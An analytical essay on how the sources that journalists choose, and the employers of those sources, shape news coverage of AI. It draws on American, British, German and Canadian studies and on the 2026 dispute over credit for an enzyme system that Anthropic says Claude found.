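British coverage may have looked more hopeful than it was because, according to Vicsek et al., Brennen and his co-authors studied only texts about the future. In the American sample, 90 percent of articles focused on the present. Among those that dealt only with the present, drawbacks dominated in 48 percent and benefits in 39 percent. Articles that touched on the future were more favourable, and four of the five that were mainly about it emphasised benefits. Selecting only predictions from the same three American newspapers would have made their coverage look much more optimistic.

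The two studies are therefore compatible, even though one describes faith in AI as a solution to nearly any problem and the other mild disappointment. They also cover different countries and periods.

Nielsen cites other studies with results similar to the British work, including a review of 30 studies by Saba Rebecca Brause and her co-authors, who found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the research on AI news. Industry sources are also common in that news, but this doesn't show that they cause the positive tone, because the two may not occur in the same articles. Half of the articles in the *Post* were cost-dominant, in a sample where three-quarters of all articles cited someone from business.

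### Coverage since ChatGPT

Vicsek et al. studied a year of coverage that ended five months before the release of ChatGPT, during a dip in the number of articles about AI. They note that most studies of later coverage analyse only headlines or parts of articles, because there are so many articles. Most quotations are in the text that these studies leave out, which makes it harder to relate tone to sources.

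Studies of the later period also disagree about the tone of coverage. According to *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024), coverage of generative AI was mostly neutral to positive, but more reserved on regulation and security. Vicsek et al. cite other work, including by Ryazanov and colleagues, that suggests coverage emphasized concerns and risks more after ChatGPT than before. The researchers used different articles and methods, so they could all be right about the texts they examined.

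There is more agreement on the need to consider sources' relation to the technology. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, analysed who spoke in articles about text-generating AI in ten German newspapers between November 2022 and April 2024. Scientists and businesspeople appeared almost equally often, which seems to contradict the view that industry dominates AI news.

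Lüders and colleagues also classified the speakers by their kind of expertise. Epistemic experts study how the technology works and can explain its limits, while performative experts have the skills to build applications with it. Developers' practical expertise dominated, and independent evaluations of how the technology works were scarce. So a count by employer can look balanced even when most of the technical knowledge in the news comes from people who make AI products. If the American pattern also held in Germany, the German articles would be more positive than the equal numbers of scientists and businesspeople suggest. But the figures from Lüders and colleagues do not show how tone varied with the speaker.

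Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that *Times* and *Journal* coverage of generative AI most often discussed its societal and economic effects. Reporters writing about effects on schools or jobs can interview people who have never developed an AI product. Any change in tone since 2022 could therefore come from new subjects, new sources or both, and comparing average tone before and after 2022 would not separate these causes.

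### Experiments that change the source

An experiment can separate the effect of the source from the effect of the story by randomly assigning who appears to be speaking. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) describes such an experiment with 2,142 people in the United States. Some participants read a positive text about how AI could save energy, others read a negative text about how much electricity it uses, and a control group read neither. Each text was attributed to either a scientist or a journalist.

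Participants then rated the effect they expected AI to have on the environment, from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. Compared with that group, the texts changed the ratings as follows:

| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Who delivered the text made almost no difference, although its content had a large effect. Of the many other outcomes Brodeur and colleagues measured, the messenger affected only one, the preference for a refrigerator with AI.

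This suggests that sources affect an article's tone mainly through what they contribute to it. A developer's praise for AI may affect readers in much the same way as a reporter making the same points without quoting anyone. But scientists and journalists both seem independent of the companies that sell AI, so participants might have reacted differently to a chief executive, who has an obvious stake in it.

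*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) includes AI companies among the sources it compares. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at an invented social media post about a risk from AI. Zhang attributed each post to an AI system, scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media or popular science commentators. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared and trusted AI. All the posts described risks, so the experiment can test how people respond when a company warns about AI, but not when it praises its own product.

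Both experiments also measure how readers react, whereas the claim about tone concerns what reporters write. The two are easy to confuse. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI’s future as much as the technology* (2026), which announced the American results, said that media optimism or pessimism strongly influences expectations about AI. However, Vicsek et al. analysed newspaper articles and did not ask readers what they expected.

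A direct test of the tone claim would need an experiment on reporters. A researcher could give a hundred of them the same announcement of a new AI product, the same test results and the same deadline. Half, chosen at random, would interview the developer, and the other half an independent tester. Coders who did not know whom each reporter had interviewed would then judge the tone of the reporter's own sentences, with quotations and paraphrases removed. If the reporters who interviewed the developer still wrote more favourably, the difference would come from the sources, since the event would be the same and the interviews would have been assigned at random. Using reporters from several newspapers would also show whether some of them resist a developer's influence better than others, as the figures for the *Times* and the *Journal* suggest.

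## How a source's employer affects what is said about disputed questions

A source can influence a story by choosing which question to answer. When asked about hiring software, an engineer at the company that sells it may talk about how well it ranks applicants, while an employment lawyer may talk about how a rejected applicant can appeal. According to research on how Canadian experts framed the ethics of AI, such choices tend to favour the source's own institution.

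Differences between what company scientists and professors say are not enough to support the claim that employers influence what sources say. People at the same institution can also agree for reasons unrelated to pleasing their employer.

### Four ways to connect an employer with an opinion

Suppose a scientist at an AI company tells a reporter that software will soon do most AI research, and a professor tells the same reporter that it won't. There are at least four possible explanations, and each predicts different evidence:

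| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The scientist joined the company because she already expected rapid progress. | She held the same opinion before she took the job. |
| Incentives | The company rewards optimism, or the university rewards doubt. | People say something different when nobody can identify them, or after they leave. |
| Information | The scientist has seen internal results that the professor has not. | Outsiders move towards her opinion when the company shows them the results. |
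| Questions | The reporter asked the scientist what AI will do, and the professor what could go wrong. | The difference shrinks when an interviewer asks both the same questions. |

None of these tests gives a clear answer. People who leave a company can speak more freely, but they may have left because they never agreed with their colleagues. An employee who repeats the company's view anonymously may sincerely believe it, but may have come to believe it because her career depended on it. Several explanations can also be true of one person. For example, an enthusiast might join a company, see impressive results there, win promotion for talking about them and then get calls from reporters who want a prediction.

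A reporter should respond differently depending on the explanation. If incentives are the problem, it helps to call someone who does not depend on the company. If the scientist has better information, leaving her out removes the person who knows most. If the difference comes from the questions asked, the reporter can fix it without finding new sources.

Comparing groups alone leaves all four possibilities open. *The hopes and fears of artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study in the journal *AI & Society*, compares politicians, consultancies and lay users. Consultancies may sell advice on adopting AI, politicians need votes, and lay users may know the technology only from using it. Because these groups differ in their interests, their information and the questions people usually ask them, a difference in their views would not show which of these factors mattered. The comparison is still a useful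 reminder that disputes about AI extend beyond companies and universities. An article that quotes one executive and one professor can look balanced while leaving out all three groups.

### Professors with company ties

The effect of affiliation is harder to study when an expert has more than one. This is common among the experts reporters favour, according to the Reuters Institute's 2019 study of 300 British and American academics. The researchers searched Google Scholar for self-described specialists in AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks who had an academic email address. They chose the 300 by counting how often each name appeared alongside AI-related keywords in 34 British and 80 American news outlets between September 1980 and September 2019.

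Of the 300 scholars, 49 (16 percent) had an industry affiliation. They received 64.8 percent of the news mentions but 18.3 percent of the academic citations.

The researchers also modelled the number of mentions using five factors: citations, academic field, length of career, gender and industry affiliation. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary widely, such as news mentions, where most people have none and a few have dozens. In simplified form, the model is:

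ln(expected mentions) = *a* + *b*₁ × industry + *b*₂ × citations + *b*₃ × field + *b*₄ × career length + *b*₅ × gender

"Industry" is 1 for a scholar with a company tie and 0 for one without. Because the left side of the equation is a logarithm, a company tie multiplies the expected number of mentions by e to the power of *b*₁, if the other factors stay the same. The multiplier was 34.6 in Britain and 20.6 in the United States, making a company tie the strongest predictor in the model.

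Simple averages give smaller differences than the model does. In Britain, 20 scholars with company ties received 56.6 percent of the mentions and 130 others received the rest, so the average scholar with a tie was mentioned about 8.5 times as often as the average scholar without one. In the United States, 29 scholars with ties received 71.9 percent of the mentions, and the ratio was about 10.7. The model's multipliers are probably higher because they account for the other four factors, and the Reuters Institute warns that these multipliers are very uncertain.

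The label "academic" can hide a source's industry ties. Only 12 scholars in the study had more than 30 mentions. Eleven of them had worked as university faculty and nine had strong industry ties, so at least eight had both. A reporter could have accurately introduced any of those eight as a professor, and a study that counted them as academics would have concluded that independent experts were well represented.

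Some of these academics had taken leave from their universities, and others split their time between a university and a company. Of the 150 British scholars, 130 had no industry affiliation. One British journalist's complaint that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind", Google's AI laboratory, was therefore an exaggeration, but it may well describe the academics the journalist was used to seeing in print.

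A company can also have ties to an institution without employing anyone there. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with two American research organisations, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, to extend the use of its AI model Claude in the life sciences. A biologist's job title at either institute would not show whether she works on the project every day or knows about it only from the announcement.

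The study measured how often scholars appeared, but not what they said. The Reuters Institute considered it unclear how industry affiliation affects the way AI researchers discuss their work in public. The study also gave each scholar a single industry label for mentions spanning 39 years, so some mentions may predate the scholar's tie to a company. It therefore shows that people with two affiliations are prominent in the news, which is a reason to test the institution claim but not evidence for it. Research on tone cannot settle the question either. Vicsek et al. found a more positive tone in articles that relied only on people with a stake in the product, but a positive answer can still address the question that critics wanted to discuss.

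### Company and university researchers on automated AI research

Comparing researchers' opinions by employer requires asking them the same questions. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI systems would automate AI research and what would follow. One possibility was an intelligence explosion, in which AI repeatedly develops better AI until people are no longer needed in the process.

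Seven participants worked for leading AI companies (the study included xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) and four had left such companies. Nine were at universities, three elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own field through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only new ideas could overcome. One doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could come up with an idea that changes a field. The divide was not complete, since one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company scientist expected the change to be gradual rather than explosive.

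The two groups agreed more about the risks. Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Since only 16 participants worked outside universities, at least four of the nine academics must have named it too.

Participants offered three of the four explanations themselves:

- **Selection.** Company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave universities to join the leading companies.
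- **Incentives.** More sceptical participants pointed out that companies depend on investors and therefore have reason to exaggerate. Universities had pressures of their own. A doctoral student said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture.
- **Information.** A former company scientist put the difference down largely to first-hand experience. People inside the companies remembered what the systems could do two and four years earlier, and which objections had since turned out to be wrong.

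These are participants' theories about themselves and one another. The claim that academics could lose funding for discussing the subject, for example, came from a company scientist.

Differences in reporters' questions, the remaining explanation, cannot explain the whole divide, because the interviewers asked everyone the same questions, apart from follow-ups. The divide also appeared even though participants were anonymous, which should have weakened their employers' influence over what they said. This suggests that company researchers are not simply repeating in public what their employers want to hear, although the study had no comparison group of people speaking under their own names.

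The four former company researchers could in principle help separate the effect of incentives from the effect of information, since they had seen the internal results but no longer worked there. Their views were mixed on how clear the path was. Four people are too few to learn much from, especially since nobody recorded what they thought before they joined or left.

The study has other limits. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and the 14 percent who agreed to take part probably include many with strong opinions on the subject. They found seven participants through publications, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from a training programme for AI safety research. Seniority may also explain part of the divide, because five of the nine academics were doctoral students, while all the current company employees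 were research scientists. One researcher developed the coding categories alone, so the study has no measure of intercoder reliability. Claude sorted the participants into the groups shown in the charts. The interviews are also more than a year old, which is a long time for forecasts about AI.

Even a perfect measurement of the divide between company and academic researchers would not show that their opinions serve their institutions. That also requires a way to tell whose interests an opinion serves. A forecast that AI will soon improve itself may attract investors to a company, but it may also attract regulators, particularly if the company's own scientists call it a severe risk. Academics' doubts could help them defend the value of human research, but could also make their work look less urgent to funders. If researchers decide which institution an opinion favours only after hearing it,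 they will nearly always find one.

### Coverage of an enzyme system found with AI

A dispute in September and October 2026 shows how sources can have a stake in the question a story covers. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) introduced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. About 950 copies of Claude had spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They started with over 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them, as Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes.

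One system, from viruses that infect bacteria, combines a known reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The layout resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats are copied into short RNA molecules during infection, but nobody yet knows what the system does.

This left reporters to work out whether it was an important discovery, whether somebody else had found it first, and how much of the work people did.

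*The New York Times* published a story by Carl Zimmer on 27 September, and CNN published one by Katie Hunt on 8 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) and Recul, the sources included:

| Source | Story | Affiliation | Interest in the dispute | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario Rodríguez Mestre | *Times* and CNN | Computational biologist, University of Copenhagen | Could lose credit for unpublished work | Who was first, and the human role |
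| Seth Shipman | *Times* | Bioengineer, Gladstone Institutes and University of California, San Francisco | Counts himself among those who knew of such systems | Who was first |
| Anthropic, in a statement | *Times* | Developer of Claude | Sells Claude and did the research | Who was first, and use of customers' data |
| Aaron Engelhart | CNN | Associate professor, University of Minnesota | None reported | Importance of the discovery |

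Anthropic did not respond to CNN's emailed request for comment.

Three of the four sources are academics, but readers can infer little from that label about their interests in the dispute. Mestre was a party to it. He and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years and had shared unpublished information with Claude, which they used to write code and draft manuscripts. He told CNN the two groups had made "essentially the same finding". Engelhart had no reported claim to the result, and said it did not demonstrate gene editing or explain how the system worked.

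The Irish Times reprinted the *Times* story as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). That headline is about the human role, but much of what Mestre and Shipman told the *Times* concerned who made the discovery first. An earlier discovery by people in Copenhagen does not show that Claude needed help, because two groups can find the same thing independently. The two questions are connected only if information from Copenhagen reached Claude or the people directing it. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used his team's conversations to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

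CNN put the dispute in its headline, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), with quotation marks around "Claude-led". The summary below it credited Anthropic's laboratory with using AI agents to make the discovery, whereas Anthropic's own headline credited Claude. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) appeared in *Smithsonian* magazine two days after the *Times* story. Its introduction called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own", which treats the question in the *Times* headline as settled.

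Anthropic had a reasonable case. It said it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, and scientists usually credit published results because others can check them. It also acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase, so when Shipman said "many of us know about these systems," he could have meant the enzymes or the whole arrangement, including the repeats.

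Mestre's case was reasonable too. Researchers often work on a finding for years before they publish it, and he said his team had known about the repeats for more than a year. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and said he could not demonstrate that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the company suggested. Mestre may have noticed the repeats first and Anthropic may have been the first to describe them publicly, in which case each would be partly right.

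Even Anthropic's accounts differed in emphasis when describing the human role. According to the announcement, the scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". The technical report, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, described a search without human intervention, after which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. These statements are compatible if "the discovery" means only the search, but if it includes working out what the agents had found, people did more than write a prompt.

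Outside scientists also disagreed about this. In comments that Recul reports, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems were good at "grunt work" when experts directed them, and noted that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought something had really changed, because the agents had used their own judgement about what mattered in the data. Both men work at universities, so a count by affiliation would put them in the same category despite their disagreement.

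People in industry also disagreed with each other. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes a biologist's viral post arguing that finding an odd group of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. The chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post, but Anthropic's announcement opened with famous discoveries, including CRISPR, that began when a scientist noticed something odd. The history of CRISPR gives some support to both views, since somebody had to notice the repeats, but they became useful only after others worked out their function.

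The announcement also quoted Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Broad Institute, who had read the research and called it "genuinely intriguing". Zhang may have no stake in Anthropic's success, but a reporter who copied his comment would be quoting a scientist whom the company had selected.

The case fits several explanations. Anthropic had an incentive to present the result as Claude's achievement, since it sells Claude and was introducing a new laboratory. The two sides also had different information: Anthropic had the records of the search, and Mestre had his team's unpublished drafts. The reporters' questions may have mattered too, since Engelhart might have had opinions about who deserved credit, and Shipman about what the repeats were for. One case can illustrate these explanations but cannot prove any of them. This case also attracted attention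 because people objected to the announcement, so it cannot show how reporters treat undisputed company discoveries.

### What disclosing interests can correct

Disclosure works best when readers would otherwise misunderstand who is speaking. Vence's *“Heroes of CRISPR” Disputed* reports that during an earlier dispute over CRISPR, Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, published a history of the technique in the scientific journal *Cell*. His institute co-owned CRISPR patents and was fighting over them at the time, but the article did not disclose this potential conflict of interest. One sentence would have told readers that Lander's employer could benefit from how he divided the credit.

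The same remedy works for professors with company jobs. "A professor at Toronto who also works for Google" is only slightly longer than "a professor at Toronto", and it lets readers decide how much the second job matters. It is less clear which weaker ties to mention. If a newspaper mentioned every partnership between a scientist's institution and an AI company, it would warn readers about many people who had no dealings with the company. Readers might then ignore the warnings that matter, or dismiss an accurate statement because of who made it.

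Readers cannot learn from the disclosure of a source's employer what the source would have said in a different job. If an article notes that a scientist works for an AI company, readers still can't tell whether she adopted the company's opinions or joined because she already shared them. Disclosure also doesn't make up for questions the reporter never asked, or for patients and workers the reporter never called.

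Disclosing a source's interests cannot replace missing evidence. A reporter covering the enzyme dispute could state that Anthropic sells Claude and that Mestre hopes for recognition of his own work. Readers would then know what each stood to gain, but someone would still have to compare the dates on Mestre's drafts with Anthropic's search records to find out who saw the repeats first.

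## Whether expert sources kept controversy out of Canadian AI news

The argument about Anthropic's enzyme system reached the news because a scientist objected and reporters quoted him. The claim that expert sources reduce controversy is about the opposite case, where reporters keep calling experts who support AI and readers seldom come across an objection. The evidence for this claim comes from Canada, where the neural network pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio live and work, and where the federal government has committed more than a billion dollars to AI.

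Hernandes and Corsi took the claim from "Freezing out", a journal article by members of Shaping AI, a research project with teams in Canada, Germany, France and Britain. In *Entraîner l'actualité*, the Canadian team's long report on newspapers, Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues found that a few computer scientists appeared again and again and that well-known critics were rare. They also argue that these scientists helped to close disputes about AI, but this is harder to establish because they did not compare articles that relied on the scientists with articles that did not.

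### Ten years of articles and fourteen interviews

The team wanted to study 13 outlets but could afford articles from only five. They collected 7,244 articles from 2012 to 2021: 2,788 from *The Globe and Mail*, 2,295 from *La Presse*, 1,152 from *Le Devoir*, 954 from the *Toronto Star* and 55 from the magazine *Maclean's*. The search terms included "AI", "algorithm" and "machine learning", or their French equivalents.

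Dandurand and colleagues used spaCy to extract names, as Hernandes and Corsi did. They first tried to find topics with LDA and two other common methods, but the groups were lopsided and the topics seemed meaningless. They switched to Top2Vec, a program that places articles with similar meanings close together and treats each dense cluster as a topic. It found 39 topics in French and 55 in English, which the researchers sorted into broader themes.

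Between June and September 2021, the team also interviewed 14 journalists who had covered AI, for one to two hours each. Half worked in English and half in French. Nine lived in Quebec, six were freelancers and only one was a woman. The explanation of how experts close disputes rests largely on these interviews, because a list of names doesn't show why reporters contacted those people.

### The people the newspapers named

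Only a handful of politicians and technology leaders, such as Elon Musk, appeared more often than Bengio. These are the counts for him and some others:

| Name | Who it is | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Computer scientist, founder of the research institute Mila | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Computer scientist, University of Toronto and Google | 190 | 117 |
| The Terminator | Killer robot in a series of films | 79 | – |
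| Stephen Hawking | Physicist who warned about AI | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné | Co-founder of the company Element AI | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau | Computer scientist, McGill University and Facebook | 48 | 30 |
| Yann LeCun | Computer scientist, Facebook (now Meta) | 24 | 15 |
| Yves Gingras | Historian of science, critical of the AI field | 8 | 7 |

Dandurand and colleagues conclude that critical voices were badly lacking, noting that no critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, did not appear more than 40 times either. But the gap in appearances between Bengio and Gingras is too large to dismiss. A regular reader would have come across Bengio many times and could easily have missed Gingras.

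Sorting people into promoters and critics is also rather coarse. Bengio fiercely opposed autonomous weapons during these years, as the Canadian team acknowledges. An article quoting him on that subject would have contained a critical voice, but a count by name puts it with the promoters.

Like the Brazilian figures, the Canadian ones count mentions, so they do not show who spoke. Nielsen calls the Canadian situation very similar to the British one, but Brennen, Howard and Nielsen counted sources in their British study. The difference seems to matter. Bengio's name appears 491 times in 344 articles, so at least 197 of them must have named him only once. An article that quotes someone at length usually repeats the name, so many of these may have mentioned him only in passing, for example as the founder of Mila. Likewise, at least 55 of the 63 articles that named Hawking did so once. He died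 in 2018, so reporters could not have interviewed him for later stories. The counts also include the Terminator, a fictional character that had more mentions than Hawking but could not have been a source.

The report also cites earlier research in which Bengio appeared in 93 percent of *La Presse*'s articles on AI. In this collection, he was named in at most 15 percent of the newspaper's articles, and that assumes all 344 articles naming him came from *La Presse*. The earlier research must have used a much narrower selection.

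### Business pages and public money

Canadian newspapers often covered AI as a business story. Dandurand and colleagues give the share of French-language articles in business pages as nearly 45 percent in their summary and 33.39 percent in the main text. The lower figure is more credible because they give the counts behind it, 1,108 of 3,318 articles. The share was 22.5 percent in *Le Devoir*, which means it was about 39 percent in *La Presse*. The English-language articles came without section information.

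Business, the economy and funding also formed the largest thematic group, with 2,526 articles, ahead of the 2,010 about uses of AI in fields such as health care, transport and farming.

A business story can still contain a dispute. Many of the articles were about robots taking jobs, and they differed on how many jobs would be lost and what would happen to wages. But they mostly assumed that automation would happen, and included very little argument about whether it should. An article on supermarkets without cashiers, for example, raised questions about privacy and surveillance, then told retailers to retrain their staff.

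The newspapers paid little attention to who was funding AI research. In 2018, the federal government committed nearly a billion dollars to five "superclusters", alliances of companies, universities and other organisations. One of them, Montreal-based Scale AI, promotes the use of AI in supply chains. Several articles about the announcement repeated a quotation from a politician rather than an AI expert. In it, the innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, compared the plan to Silicon Valley.

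Journalists had plenty to question. In late 2020, the Parliamentary Budget Officer, who analyses federal spending for legislators, could not tell whether the superclusters were speeding up innovation. That October, Konrad Yakabuski, a columnist for *The Globe and Mail*, wrote that the strategy was likely to fail. But none of the 14 journalists questioned the close ties between universities, companies and government as a concern for democracy. One explained that the news was what investors funded, and that reporters seldom discussed who controlled the money.

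### How a few scientists could come to speak for AI

The proposed explanation starts with reporters on tight deadlines who don't understand neural networks. They call a computer scientist, get a clear answer and keep the number for later stories. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), an article for general readers, quotes a journalist who asked who could discuss AI better than "the one who is actually making it".

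A freelancer told the Canadian team that he might have two days to write a 1,000-word column for $200, while the team had several people and many months to study the same question. So he called people he already knew, who answered the phone and whose opinions he could predict. He thought journalists would call ethicists for articles about ethics, but not for one about a new mapping app.

Reporters may find it hard to disagree with the scientists they interview. Another journalist said that even a colleague with a strong background in mathematics would struggle to stay critical in front of Bengio because he explains things so well. Dandurand and colleagues call such scientists an "obligatory passage point", a term from the sociologist Michel Callon, meaning that information about AI has to go through them to reach the public.

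The scientists also comment on subjects outside their field. In September 2020, Bengio told the *Montreal Gazette* that a COVID-19 exposure app would fail unless political leaders persuaded people to use it. He had a stake in the question because Mila had developed its own app. He was probably right about persuasion, but his research on neural networks did not make him an authority on public health campaigns.

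Finally, the scientists have ties to many of the organisations that benefit from AI's success. Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal, headed Mila and co-founded Element AI. Hinton worked for Google and advised the Vector Institute, a research centre in Toronto, and Pineau split her time between McGill and Facebook. All three had advisory or decision-making roles at CIFAR, which distributed federal research money, some of it to centres they led. Dandurand and colleagues therefore argue that the scientists appear in the news "not only as AI experts, but also as spokespeople for this network".

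Each of these steps is plausible, and the interviews support the first three quite well. The interviews are weaker evidence of how the scientists affected disputes, because journalists can explain why they called Bengio but not what they would have written if they had called someone else.

### From disputes to "ethics"

According to the Canadian team, the scientists and their allies often calmed disputes by turning them into questions of ethics. The main example is the Montreal Declaration for responsible AI, launched in 2018 after about two years of consultation. Companies, governments and research institutions can choose to follow its ten principles, which include privacy, fairness and democratic participation.

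A story about the declaration has no obvious opponent to quote, because nobody campaigns against responsible AI. Dandurand and colleagues found that newspapers focused on how the declaration was drafted and what effects it might have. They paid little attention to whether voluntary principles were enough or why Canada had no binding rules. This coverage suits AI companies, which can sign the declaration and then ignore it without breaking any law.

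Coverage of self-driving cars followed a similar pattern. Newspapers asked whether a car that could not avoid a crash should hit a jogger or endanger its passenger. This is a version of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. People can debate it without questioning whether the cars will arrive or who will profit from them. One journalist said reporters raised such questions but did not pursue them.

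However, the Canadian team also calls ethics the main source of criticism of AI in the news. From 2012 to 2016, reporters mostly introduced AI as an exciting novelty and explained what it might do. Ethical concerns became common later. When *La Presse* interviewed an ethicist involved in the declaration, he talked about job losses and the power of the largest technology companies. This coverage seems mild compared with a debate about binding law, but it was more critical than what the same newspapers had published a few years earlier.

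Despite the focus on ethics, the news still covered legal questions. Pierre Trudel, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, repeatedly used his column in *Le Devoir* to call for modern privacy legislation. He too was an expert, yet he kept raising a dispute that the voluntary principles had supposedly settled.

### Sidewalk Labs and the meaning of closure

Closure is the process by which people stop treating a controversy as open, whether or not anyone has resolved it. The history of Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, shows how this can happen.

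In 2017, Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs won a competition to help develop a 12-acre former industrial site on Toronto's waterfront. It promised crossings that would give disabled pedestrians more time and buildings that would be heated only when necessary. Both required sensors, and critics asked what Alphabet would do with data about people who walked past.

Sidewalk Labs hired Ann Cavoukian, a well-known privacy consultant. Dandurand and colleagues write that her appointment made the project more credible and helped to calm the argument about data. The argument resumed when the company developed software that mapped commuters' journeys using data from their phones. Sidewalk Labs then proposed an independent trust to manage what it called "urban data". The proposal made the dispute worse, and Cavoukian was among several people who resigned. Residents organised under the name #BlockSidewalk, and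 the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three levels of government.

Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in 2020, during the pandemic. This ended the dispute over its plan, but nobody had settled who may collect data in a public street, so another company with a similar plan could start the same argument.

An expert helped close this controversy for a while, as the Canadian team's theory predicts. But she was a privacy specialist whom the company had hired, and her resignation then gave the company's critics a stronger case. The AI scientists at the centre of the theory play no part in the team's account of the story. The cancellation of the project ended the controversy for good.

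### Element AI and Clearview AI

The theory fits Element AI better. Bengio and Gagné founded the Montreal company in 2016, and newspapers presented it as a possible Canadian rival to Google. One journalist told the Canadian team that several reporters knew it had no working product or service, despite its public statements and the millions it had raised. Coverage stayed favourable until November 2020, when the American company ServiceNow agreed to buy it. *The Globe and Mail* later reported a price of $230 million, which left the founders' stakes nearly worthless. The local press became only modestly more critical after that.

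This case best supports the claim that expert sources reduce controversy, since a famous scientist had a direct interest in the company and reporters held back what they knew. But it is not clear that they held back because of him, and another interview suggests a different reason. An experienced reporter and two colleagues looked for factories in Quebec that used AI and found partnerships, funding and a few trivial applications. One small company said its system was ready to take over the production line, but when the reporter visited, it was not. He wrote the article and set it aside, hoping the company would eventually switch the system on, which it still had not done in 2021.

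In this case, the reporter had already realized that his sources' claims were misleading, so a more critical expert could have told him little that he had not seen for himself. He had the evidence and a finished draft but did not publish it because he and his newsroom did not think of failure as news. The article eventually appeared, with the failures in its last section.

Clearview AI, an American company with no celebrated Canadian scientist to speak for it, built a facial recognition tool from pictures it took from social media without permission. Its Canadian users included the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and nearly twenty other police services. Clearview stopped all its work in Canada while the federal privacy commissioner was investigating. Many technology journalists called for stronger laws, but Dandurand and colleagues say the scandal only briefly paused the enthusiasm for an AI-driven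 industrial revolution.

This dispute faded from the news, but that is weak evidence that anybody suppressed it, because the company had left and legislation takes years. If even controversies without a trusted defender fade from the news after a while, then fading alone cannot show that trusted defenders are responsible.

### Other explanations for the same pattern

The team could have compared how often sources contradicted one another in articles that relied on scientists like Bengio and in articles that did not, but it did not divide the articles this way. Vicsek et al. did compare US articles by type of source, but they measured tone, and an article can be positive and still report a dispute.

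The best-known scientists can have had only a limited direct effect on the coverage. According to the published counts, Bengio, Hinton, Gagné, Pineau and LeCun appeared in at most 538 of the 7,244 articles, or 7.4 percent, and in fewer if some articles named more than one of them. If none of those 538 articles contained disagreement and 30 percent of the others did, the overall share would be 28 percent. Replacing all five with people who provoked as much disagreement as everyone else would raise it by only two percentage points.

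Their indirect influence could be larger. One journalist attended Bengio's lectures at the Université de Montréal when no other reporters did, and what he learned there may have shaped articles that never mention Bengio. Reporters also read one another's work. The team also had less famous computer scientists in mind, and nobody has counted all of them. But these possibilities make the claim harder to test, because an expert could have reduced controversy in articles that show no trace of that expert.

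Another problem is that the collection includes irrelevant articles. Because the search terms included the abbreviation "IA", it picked up articles about iA, a Canadian insurance and financial company. It also picked up video game reviews, in which "AI" often means the computer-controlled characters. One topic consisted of the *Toronto Star*'s reports on junior hockey games in Quebec, which matched the search because each ended with a note that an AI tool had generated it.

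The team excluded the unrelated topics when it analysed the themes but kept the articles in the collection, which affects the results. News about the insurer could have raised the share of articles in business pages. Hockey results and game reviews make AI coverage look less controversial than it was, since no one disputes the technology in them. They also make the five scientists look less prominent. If half of the collection were irrelevant, the scientists could have appeared in up to 15 percent of the remaining articles.

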